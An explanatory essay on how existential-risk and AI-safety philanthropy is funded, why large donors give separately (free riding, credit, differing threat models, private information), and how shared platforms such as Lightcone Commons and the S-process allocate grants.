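# Coordinated philanthropy for existential-risk causes: why funders give separately and whether shared funding platforms help

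## Who pays for work on existential risk, and how a grant is made

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Commonly cited examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Research institutes, think tanks, training programmes and campaign groups work to lower these risks. Most of them are charities with little or nothing to sell, so they depend on donations, and a small number of very rich people and foundations give most of the money. Grantmakers find and assess projects and recommend them to donors.

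Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005. A handful of private donors paid for the early work. Ten years later Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder, entered the field, and AI has since come to dominate giving on existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the older funders, directed about 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Most of the available figures therefore concern AI safety, meaning research and policy work to keep AI from causing catastrophes.

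### From application to payment

Suppose a new research group applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to pay its first salaries. The fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The grant platform Manifund describes the procedure in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest it keeps up to date. The group first applies for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant made outside the main rounds. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. Grantmakers call it regranting when a funder gives a chosen individual a budget to grant at their own discretion. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the group a place in the next full round.

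A careful funder then does due diligence, which means checking the proposal before committing money. A reviewer looks at the people and their past work, asks whether the plan could succeed and whether it could do harm, and goes through the budget. The reviewer also tries to judge the group's room for more funding, which is how much more money it could use well beyond what it already expects. Some of the checking is legal. For example, a private foundation in the United States has to supervise how the recipient spends the money if the recipient is not a public charity.

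The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time reviewers, called recommenders, to decide on grants. Donors delegate part of their money to them through a simulation called the S-process. Twelve recommenders worked on the main 2026 round. Applications closed on April 22 and the fund published its recommendations on September 30, so applicants waited more than five months. The round's 115 grants totaled $63.13 million, of which Tallinn paid $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

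A recommendation does not guarantee payment. The recommended total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after publication, and on October 3 the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. By then the recipient had already received the money through an earlier Speculation Grant.

The payment itself can take several routes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists its gifts on its *Support us* page. In January 2025 Tallinn gave it $600,000 from a donor-advised fund, and in the same month Leopold Aschenbrenner paid for a benchmark pilot with $200,000 that went through Manifund. Five legal forms recur in this field, and they differ mainly in tax treatment and in what the money may do in politics:

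- A 501(c)(3), which takes its name from a section of the US tax code, is a tax-exempt charity. Donors can deduct their gifts; the charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates.
- A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that usually draws on one person, family or company. It generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, and it cannot fund election campaigns.
- A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction on paying in and can advise on grants years later, since no annual payout rule applies.
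- A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation. It may lobby freely and do some campaigning, but donors cannot deduct their gifts as charity.
- An LLC, or limited liability company, is an ordinary company. Its owner can use it for gifts, investments or political spending, without a foundation's tax benefits or payout rule.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz started with his wife, Cari Tuna, and Good Ventures still supplies most of its money. Coefficient Giving has begun to look for other donors. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

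Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its biosecurity funding also rose, from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026.

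Longview Philanthropy recommends grants to wealthy donors and also runs some pooled funds, in which one decision-maker or procedure allocates several donors' money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund started in 2017, made small grants to individuals and new projects, totaling about $5 to 6 million a year through 2024. In August 2026 its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund, which started in 2023, lets applicants post proposals in public and gives budgets to regrantors. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, is a funding platform, a shared system that several funders use to choose grants. Its funders share applications, reviews and software. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have arrived.

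The table gives Manifund's figures for AI safety as of November 1, 2026. Many are estimates, and some money appears in two rows.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How applicants get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own search; some open calls, with decisions within 3 months |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Its own search; occasional calls |
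| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own search; most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Speculation Grant form, then a full round |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | $45M | Rolling form, feeding regular rounds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No open application |
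| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Occasional calls |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11M | Forms of 15 to 45 minutes; average waits of 5 days to about 4 weeks |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Proposal of 1 to 3 pages; first answer within 21 days |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Public proposal; a decision can take days |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Form; 6 to 8 weeks by its own account |

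In early 2025 more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and a typical grantee of the foundation might get 80% of its budget from it. Coefficient Giving's share of the table's total is about 72% for 2025 and 54% of the money expected in 2026, but that drop depends on funders' plans. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of AI safety grants by November, and without its $250 million Coefficient's 2026 share would be about 62%. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, though it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

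Coefficient's share also differs from the Good Ventures share, which is lower because some of the money Coefficient moves belongs to other donors. But Moskovitz paid nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, so two rows that look independent of him partly depend on his money. These corrections work in opposite directions, and the published figures do not allow an exact share for 2026. "Somewhat more than half" is probably still about right.

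Little of the growth comes from new funders. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund published in July, noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

Below the largest funders, the field is made up of many smaller ones. In 2026, Trace, a grants database compiled by Manifund, listed more than 4,500 grants made since 2003 by over 700 funders, worth about $2.8 billion in total. These figures are rough because, as Manifund warns, AI assigned most of the cause labels and the totals for funders that do not report are guesses. Some of these funders are tiny by the standards of the table. Founders Pledge, for instance, reported in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that its catastrophic-risk fund had directed just over $1 million to frontier AI in six months.

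Nearly every funder has its own form, timetable and reviewers, so a group that wants money from several has to explain its work to each one. Many groups do want several funders. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its 2025 commitments came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. Funders also duplicate each other's work. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a new public database of projects, says that "every funder independently reconstructs the same map of the ecosystem."

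Small funders can matter out of proportion to the amounts they give, because they often give first. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus grew and merged with another organisation, Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. This account comes from *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal for which Manifund picked a success, so it doesn't show how often such early grants fail.

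Even with this growth, the field is small next to other causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic giving on climate change at about $9 to 15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. The table's total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, so if climate giving had stayed the same, it would now be five to eight times as large. The comparison is loose because Coefficient may define the field more broadly than Manifund does. Its ratio implies that AI safety and security received $450 to 750 million in 2024, while the table's total for 2025 is only about $570 million.

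### New money from AI companies

The sums above may soon look small. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways some of that value could reach charity.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion at the November 23 price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) so that it could switch between forms of giving, and rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. Its main example of a use is help for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic has set no timetable for payments and has not promised any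 of the money to existential risk.

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. One estimate, at a price of $95 a share, put the pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion. Little of this can be sold or donated yet, because lock-up rules stop most holders from selling for up to 180 days, and many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

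Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. This is the largest sum but also the least certain, because Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. The lock-up on their shares can last a year.

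The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds the other large block of wealth. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued its 26% stake at about $130 billion, based on a company value of $500 billion. At investors' spring 2026 valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. The foundation has given away far less: by late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, which include curing diseases and supporting civil society.

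Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to an Associated Press story that WFTV carried. In July, Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated that forecast at an event recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger thought the arithmetic reasonable, assuming perhaps $400 billion in assets, of which donors might spend 10% a year. He compared $40 billion a year to five Gates Foundations, though it would raise total American giving by less than a tenth. He stressed that both inputs depend on the share prices of two volatile companies.

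Reich thought the forecast could be far too high or far too low. He thought it could be too high because wealthy Americans have tended to give only 1 to 1.5% a year, and wealth advisers are already steering Anthropic staff towards donor-advised funds, where money can sit for decades. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich pointed out that the industry publishes no figures for individual funds, so some accounts could pay out nothing despite that average. He thought the forecast could be too low because donors who expect AI to transform the economy within ten or twenty years have good reason to spend now.

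The forecasts cover all causes, and nobody knows what part will go to existential risk. Charities for global health and animal welfare are courting the same donors. Berger expects well under half of the money to follow the advice of existing organisations such as his own. If donors gave $40 billion in a year and 5% went to existential risk, that $2 billion would exceed the total the thirteen funders in the table expect to give in 2026. If they gave Reich's 1 to 1.5% of the same $400 billion, 5% would be $200 to 300 million, roughly what the OpenAI Foundation alone is expected to give to AI safety this year.

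## Why donors with the same goal still give separately

The funders in the table above support many of the same groups, and most would be glad to see a good project go ahead whoever paid for it. This is part of the problem, because a donor who benefits just as much when someone else pays has a reason to leave the cost to others. Donors also like to give in their own name, disagree about which dangers matter most, and know things about applicants that they cannot share with each other.

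### Free riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can keep others from benefiting. A lower risk of human extinction fits that definition very closely. Whoever pays for it bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, so people tend to free ride, leaving others to pay.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model. Each person splits a budget between private spending and a gift to the public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. In equilibrium, nobody wants to change their own gift, given what the others give. The paper proves that under weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), a review of the work that followed, notes that earlier economists had already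 shown the equilibrium to be inefficient, meaning that everyone could be better off if everyone gave more.

Suppose two people have $100 each, and each gives until the total spent on a public good equals what she keeps for herself. People behave this way if their satisfaction is ln x + ln G, where x is private spending and G is the total spent on the public good. Each gives about $33 and keeps about $67, and the good gets about $67. If they agreed to give $50 each, the good would get $100 and both would be happier.

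If $20 moves from one donor to the other, the richer one gives $53 and the poorer one gives $13, so the total is still $67. The model's best-known result, called neutrality, is that moving money among people who all keep giving leaves the total unchanged. If $40 moves instead, the poorer one stops giving and the richer one gives $70. Inequality can therefore raise the total, and *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this among the model's surprises.

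Faias and colleagues also report a 1988 result by the economist James Andreoni that when there are many possible donors, only the richest gives. Funding for existential-risk work looks a little like that, since Good Ventures supplies so much of the money. But its founders' wealth and early interest would explain its large share even if nobody else were free riding.

### Two donors and one shared project

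The model applies to philanthropists with one change. They have usually already set their money aside for charity, so the shared good competes for that money with another charity that they value more than other donors do.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $100,000 to give. Both think a shared project does 5 units of good per dollar, but it can use only $100,000. Each also has a favourite project, worth 4 units per dollar to that donor and nothing to the other. The table shows the results for each donor in thousands of units, with Ann's first, if each gives everything to one project.

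| | Ben funds the shared project | Ben funds his favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann funds the shared project** | 500, 500 | 500, 900 |
| **Ann funds her favourite** | 900, 500 | 400, 400 |

If Ben funds the shared project, Ann gets 500 from his money and another 400 by funding her favourite. If she funded the shared project too, her $100,000 would add nothing and she would get only 500. If Ben funds his favourite instead, Ann does better to fund the shared project herself (500) than to fund her own favourite (400). Ben is in the same position, so both want the project funded, but each would rather the other paid for it.

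If the donors cannot talk, each has to guess what the other will do. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each pays for the shared project with a probability of one in five. At that rate both choices are worth 500 on average, so neither donor has a reason to change. The shared project then gets nothing 64% of the time, although both donors rank it first. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes how this can happen without randomness, when each donor gives early to a second choice, assuming that the other will cover the shared favourite.

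If the donors agree to give $50,000 each to the shared project, it is fully funded, which is worth 500 to each of them. Each then gives the remaining $50,000 to a favourite, which adds 200. The total of 700 each beats the 400 they get when both give only to their favourites and the 500 they average by guessing.

An agreement to split the shared project has to be binding, because Ben gets 700 from the split but 900 if Ann pays for the whole project. If Ann pays her half, Ben stalls, and she still has her other $50,000, she would rather put it into the shared project, which she values at 5 per $1,000, than into her favourite, which she values at 4. Ben knows this, so he waits and ends up with 900. If she has already committed that money elsewhere, his best move is to pay his half, which gives him 700 instead of 650. The split therefore holds only if each donor can credibly refuse to pay more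 than their share.

The problem gets worse if the shared project is worth only 3 per dollar to each donor. Both then prefer their favourite projects whatever the other does, and they end up with 400 each. Splitting the shared project's cost evenly would give them 500 each, but either could drop out and get 550 while the other still paid half, so they need a binding promise to keep to the split. The same holds for any value between 2 and 4, where the project is worth funding for the two donors together but not for either alone, as in the economists' model.

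### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes a problem that the charity evaluator, which works mainly on global health, faced while advising Good Ventures. If two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, whichever one learns the other's plan has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell's ideal was for donors to tell each other the truth and split the gap evenly.

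A donor once privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor, who was keener on SCI, put the limit at $8.3 million. Had GiveWell acted on this information, it would have counted the donor's million towards its own target and recommended that much less from others, leaving SCI with $6.3 million. Grantmakers call it funging when one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same project, so that the first gift in effect pays for something else. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target at $6.8 million, halfway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million, and the donor accepted that as fair.

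In a comment under the post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that an even split was the best outcome only for donors who trust their own judgement over each other's. If two donors have similar values, one could fund the charity in full, and they could then pool what they know and choose the next best use of the remaining money together.

Good Ventures had enough money to fill every funding gap that GiveWell found in its top charities. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) explains why GiveWell advised against doing so. Most individuals give in December, so Good Ventures could have waited until February and covered whatever was still missing. An individual's gift would then only have saved Good Ventures money, and individuals would eventually have had a reason to stop giving. GiveWell expected them to give tens of millions of dollars that year. It also considered having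 Good Ventures match their gifts, which would have let individuals decide how much Good Ventures gave.

GiveWell decided that Good Ventures would pay for the most urgent gaps in full and cover at least half of everything GiveWell wanted donors to fund. Good Ventures' share came to about $44.4 million, including $24.9 million for urgent gaps. GiveWell admitted that the 50% figure had no deep justification. It chose a round number partly so that nobody could suspect it of working backwards from what individuals were likely to give.

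*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects to this reasoning on the grounds that Good Ventures was treating smaller donors as opponents before any of them had held back, and that its size made the comparison with an equal opponent a poor one. This objection has some merit, because GiveWell itself thought that most individuals would never notice the problem unprompted. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* reports that Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, expected them to notice eventually. He thought it might take a couple of years, and he pointed out that players in laboratory games also move slowly towards what theory predicts. Full funding may have been safe for a while with thousands of small donors, but it would be riskier among professional funders, who read each other's grant lists.

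Even when a large donor covers a fixed share of a charity's funding gap, a small gift made now can save the large donor money later. If the unfilled part of the gap carries over, the next year's gap is bigger and the large donor may pay more. GiveWell accepted this as a loose, long-run effect. It dropped the approach in 2016, and Good Ventures began to set its gifts to these charities from its own overall budget, whatever the size of their gaps.

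GiveWell has said that it could often agree on a fair split with another major donor by talking. The large funders of existential-risk work are few and mostly know each other, so they could do the same. Free riding alone does not explain why they keep separate application forms, reviewers and budgets.

### Satisfaction and credit

In the 1986 model, a donor cares only about the total given, so a dollar from someone else is as good as a dollar of one's own. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, found the consequences "very extreme and implausible". For example, if a government taxes donors and spends the money on their charity, the model implies that donors cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax. Andreoni assumed instead that people also enjoy giving, which he called a warm glow. Someone else's gift is then an imperfect substitute for one's own, and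 donors cut back by less than a dollar for each dollar that others give.

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) tested how strong the warm glow is. The experimenters paired each participant with a child whose house had burned, and the participant could give money for the American Red Cross to buy the child books. The experimenters varied their own contribution and, in effect, moved money from the participant's budget to the child's. For each dollar moved, participants cut their own gifts by 97 cents when the experimenters were giving little and by 82 cents when they were giving more. The researchers estimated that the warm glow motive was on average less than a twentieth as strong as concern for the child. About 9% of participants gave only for the warm glow.

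These participants gave small sums, for one child and with no audience, so the result may not apply to people who run foundations. Still, most of them treated other people's money as a near-perfect replacement for their own, which is a reason to take funging seriously. A strong warm glow weakens free riding, because the donor gives even when others would have paid, but it probably also makes shared funds less attractive. Andreoni modelled pleasure in the gift itself, and for a philanthropist that pleasure may well extend to choosing the project, which a pooled fund would do instead.

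Wanting credit can also lead donors to give separately. In *What Do Gifts Buy?*, Harbaugh (1995) observed that charities often publish gifts by category, such as all those above a certain amount, and that donors tend to give the minimum needed to get into a category. He inferred that donors value prestige as well as giving itself. A donor who wants recognition gets more of it by founding a project than by paying a fifth of the cost. Marcel Arsenault, who has given his own money to work on global threats, complained in *Coordinated global philanthropy needs to address global threats* that self-made donors are "excessively independent" and put independence ahead of any collective plan. This is one funder's impression of his peers and himself.

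The source of the money can also affect a project's chances. Coefficient Giving has argued that in policy work, a right-of-centre group benefits from identifiably right-of-centre donors, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. Many grantees also want each funder to provide only a minority of their budget. Coefficient Giving therefore mostly advises other AI safety donors on giving independently and seldom sets up pooled funds. In Ann and Ben's case, the shared project might be worth 5 per dollar if Ben funds it but only 3 if Ann does, so an even split would no longer be the obvious answer.

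### Different values and different threat models

The 900-to-500 gap between Ann and Ben depends on the assumption that neither values the other's favourite project. If each values the other's favourite at 2 per dollar and Ann pays for the shared project alone, she gets 700 and Ben still gets 900. If each values it at 4 per dollar, both get 900 whoever pays. Their conflict over who pays therefore comes mainly from disagreeing about how much each favourite is worth.

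Funders of AI safety disagree a good deal, partly because they hold different threat models, or accounts of how a catastrophe would happen. Manifund's mid-2026 digest of funders lists their aims. Tallinn wants to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AIs. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, funds both academic safety research and work that makes AI more capable.

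Some of these aims conflict. A donor who wants to limit the pace of AI development may think that a grant to make AI more capable does harm. If Ann thinks Ben's favourite project does 2 units of harm per dollar, funding the shared project by herself leaves her with only 300 units, because Ben can then spend all his money on something she opposes. A funder in that position will care about a partner's other grants as well as the project they share.

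Coefficient Giving says its priorities are similar to those of Good Ventures, its close partner, but it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures prefers not to fund. It cites some conservative groups working on AI policy as an example. Only donors with different preferences can fund these projects.

### What funders cannot pass on

Funders share some of what they learn, but much of the most useful knowledge about an applicant is confidential. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists what a funder needs to find out about one, including how competent they are and how strongly former colleagues would endorse them. Colleagues will answer frankly if they trust the funder to keep the answer private. Someone who reports that a founder neglects staff does not want the founder to hear about it, so a funder who forwards the report may get no frank answer next time.

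Funders often see only whether another funder approved or rejected a project. A rejection is hard to interpret, because the funder may have doubted the people, may not cover that kind of work, or may have had nobody free to review it. Funders who treat every rejection as a bad reference will pass over good projects, and those who ignore rejections will fund some that others had sound reasons to avoid.

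Confidentiality also limits who can join a shared process. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the platform's first evaluators, says the only restriction on taking part is that participants must trust one another to keep confidences. This rule allows frank discussion within the group but can exclude donors whom nobody in it knows yet.

### Who knows more than whom

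In an information asymmetry, one party knows things that another cannot easily learn. Two such asymmetries matter for this kind of giving.

Applicants know more than funders about how the work is going, which staff are about to leave, and what they would do without the money. They also know what other funders have promised, and they have some reason to understate it. If an applicant tells Ann and Ben separately that the $100,000 gap is still open, both may pay, and each ends up with 500 instead of the 700 they would have had by splitting it. Funders protect themselves with due diligence, but each does it without seeing what the others found.

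Applicants can also learn what reviewers like to hear. Mowshowitz worried that reviewing for the new platform might damage his "epistemic environment", which roughly means his ability to trust what the people around him tell him. This worried him less because he had seen no such damage in his rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he credited with an unusual effort to shut out applicants who try to game the process.

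Established funders know more than new donors. They have read years of proposals, and they know who has failed before and which groups already have money on the way. A new donor who finds a promising project without funding has to wonder whether experienced funders rejected it or never saw it. New donors also cannot easily tell which advisers are good, because advisers' track records are mostly private too. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes to narrow this gap with public reviews.

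Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, describe how they see newly rich technology workers respond to the choice of where to give. Some find it overwhelming and go back to work without giving. Others give to the first credible organisation with a compelling pitch. Many put the money in a donor-advised fund and postpone the decision. Allardice runs the charity GiveDirectly and Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which advises such donors, so both have an interest in the problem, and they give no figures on how common each response is. But these responses make sense for donors who know they cannot tell good projects from bad ones.

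An established funder also has a reason to keep its plans private. If it tells a newcomer that it will fill a gap anyway, the newcomer will probably give elsewhere. In the SCI case, the total the charity raised differed by $1 million depending on which side knew the other's plan. Ali told GiveWell that economists who design such procedures worry mostly about this kind of private information, and that he knew of no work on the coordination problem GiveWell had described. Private information is a problem for any procedure that asks donors what a project is worth to them, because Ann can get Ben to pay more of the bill by pretending to care less than she does.

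### What four possible answers would repair

Donors could respond in four ways. They could pool their decisions on a neutral platform, meant to serve all its funders alike, which could settle who pays before anyone spends. *Lightcone Commons*, the platform's announcement, promises to coordinate "splitting the bill". They could share only information, which would narrow both asymmetries and reduce accidental double funding but leave donors to decide among themselves who pays. They could join one well-staffed funder, which would stop those who joined from waiting for each other to pay and let them benefit from its private knowledge, provided they accept its values. Or they could stay independent, which would leave the free riding in place but protect projects that the largest funder undervalues or prefers not to fund.

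## The case for pooling decisions on a neutral platform

Of the four answers, a neutral platform is meant to solve the most problems. Its advocates expect it to reduce free riding, provide good judgement to donors who lack it, and spare applicants from writing the same proposal many times. Oliver Habryka launched one such platform, Lightcone Commons, with his team at Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Mowshowitz joined as an evaluator, the platform's word for a recommender. Both have a financial stake in the argument, because the platform charges 3% on top of each grant and passes another 2% to the evaluator who recommended it.

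### Why its advocates want one

Investors compete to fund a company first because early money buys the largest share, but in charity "everyone wants to be last," Lightcone Commons argues on its website. Ann and Ben were stuck in this waiting game. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of a 2023 funding round by some of the same people, calls it "donor-chicken" and says that applicants may wait weeks or months to learn whether anyone will fund them. Small experiments become harder to justify when each one brings its own wait. On a platform, donors can see who else wants to fund a project, and software divides the cost among them.

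Habryka also thinks donors choose badly when they choose alone. In *Lightcone Commons* he argues that applicants have every reason to oversell themselves, that many of the best grants are small, and that information about applicants is scattered across the internet. Many donors hand their giving to relatives or old friends, and he thinks the resulting foundations often drift away from what the donor wanted. He also thinks they seldom attract first-rate reviewers because, as he wrote at the launch, "The world's best people don't want to evaluate grants for you in-particular."

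Mowshowitz applies this to the money that AI companies' staff will soon be able to give. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* he predicts that most new donors will back safe, easily explained choices or rely on cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes. He expects some to be exploited by people who want their money, and many to give little for years. A reviewer on a platform can serve many donors at once, so busy donors can rely on the reviewer's judgement without setting up a foundation. Habryka estimates that a donor needs two or three hours per round with an evaluator they already trust, about ten to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about fifty to read the applications themselves. The fees on $1 million of grants are $50,000, probably less than the cost of one full-time grantmaker.

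Applicants fill out one short form with four questions and can edit their answers after sending it. The platform also imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the public database grantmaking.ai. An evaluator can recommend a group that never applied.

Lightcone Commons is presented as neutral because donors decide where their own money goes, unlike donors to a pooled fund, and no donor or evaluator can block anyone else's grant. Habryka hopes that people who disagree strongly on most things will still share the cost of projects they all want.

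Most of this case rests on the experience of two people who have worked on many grant rounds. They offer no figures on whether or how often donors choose worse alone. But the procedure for dividing the money is specific enough for anyone to check, and it has been in use since 2019.

### How the S-process works

The "S" in "S-process" stands for simulation. Habryka developed the procedure with Tallinn and Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

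The fund accepts applications all year through one form and reviews them when it organises a round. It draws up a list of possible recommenders with its funders and invites some of them. In 2021 Tallinn looked for varied views and a mix of new and returning recommenders, and made part of the selection at random. A round normally has six recommenders, though the 2025 and 2026 main rounds had twelve. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether someone has to stand aside. Those who stand aside may answer questions about the applicant concerned but cannot direct money to it.

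Each recommender then reads applications, talks to some of the applicants and draws a marginal value function for each project worth considering. This curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the project already has. In the 2021 version, recommenders set three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between them. The software doesn't let a curve rise, so each additional dollar is valued at no more than the one before.

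Funders draw curves too, showing how much they value letting each recommender direct the next dollar. Suppose a funder has $120,000 and scores Alice at 10 and Bob at 8, with each score falling by 1 for every $20,000 the person directs. Alice directs the first $40,000, which lowers her score to 8. She and Bob then direct equal shares of the remaining $80,000, so she directs $80,000 in total and he directs $40,000. The funder relies mostly on Alice's judgement but has some protection against her mistakes.

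The recommenders meet several times to debate the projects and change their curves as they learn. The app shows where they disagree most and charts how money would currently flow from each funder, through the recommenders, to the projects. Funders can read the notes and watch recordings of the discussions before deciding how much to trust each recommender. When the recommenders lock in their curves, the app calculates the grants, and the funders may make final changes.

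Mowshowitz described the calculation after his first round as a series of automated turns in which recommenders gave $1,000 at a time to whatever they valued most. With funders included, a simplified version looks like this:

```
STEP = $1,000
received[p] = 0 for every project p
directed[r] = 0 for every recommender r

repeat
    for each funder f with at least STEP left:
        consider only recommenders who still see a project
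            whose next dollar is worth more than 0
        r = the one for whom trust[f][r](directed[r]) is highest
        if there is no such r, or that trust is 0:
            f keeps the remaining money
        else:
            p = the project for which value[r][p](received[p]) is highest
            f pays STEP to p
            received[p] = received[p] + STEP
            directed[r] = directed[r] + STEP
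until no funder pays anything more

each funder reviews the result and may adjust the amounts
```

If someone changes a curve, the software reruns this loop and shows the new result, so recommenders and funders can see the effect before any money moves. In 2021 the list of projects also included an imaginary one called "hold," which let recommenders advise the funder to keep the money for a later round.

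Lightcone Commons uses the same idea with slightly different terms. Funders and evaluators enter a "funding order," and funders who want the same project pay in proportion to their budgets. If one funder with $1 million and another with $3 million both want a project to receive $100,000, they pay $25,000 and $75,000. If only one of them wants it to receive $150,000, that funder also pays the extra $50,000.

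### One enthusiast against the average

Suppose three recommenders direct $100,000 each. Project P can use $100,000. The first recommender thinks it does 9 units of good per dollar, and the other two think it does none. Project Q can use $300,000, and all three think it does 5 units of good per dollar.

The first recommender scores P at 9 and Q at 5, so all their turns go to P, which is full after 100 turns. The other two give all their money to Q. P gets $100,000 and Q gets $200,000. If the three averaged their scores instead, P would have 3 and Q would have 5, and Q would get the whole $300,000 because it can use that much.

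Which method does better depends on why the other two recommenders gave P a zero. If they never looked at P, or lacked the expertise to judge it, the first recommender's 9 is the only informed score, and the S-process produces 1.9 million units of good against 1.5 million for averaging. If P is in fact worthless, the S-process produces only 1 million, while averaging still produces 1.5 million. Supposing that P is worth either 9 or nothing, averaging in effect gives the enthusiast a one-in-three chance of being right. The S-process does better if the actual chance is above five in nine, or about 56%.

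The S-process therefore suits a field where good projects look strange to most reviewers and one reviewer may know a subject much better than the rest. It works less well if reviewers' enthusiasm is mostly unrelated to a project's quality.

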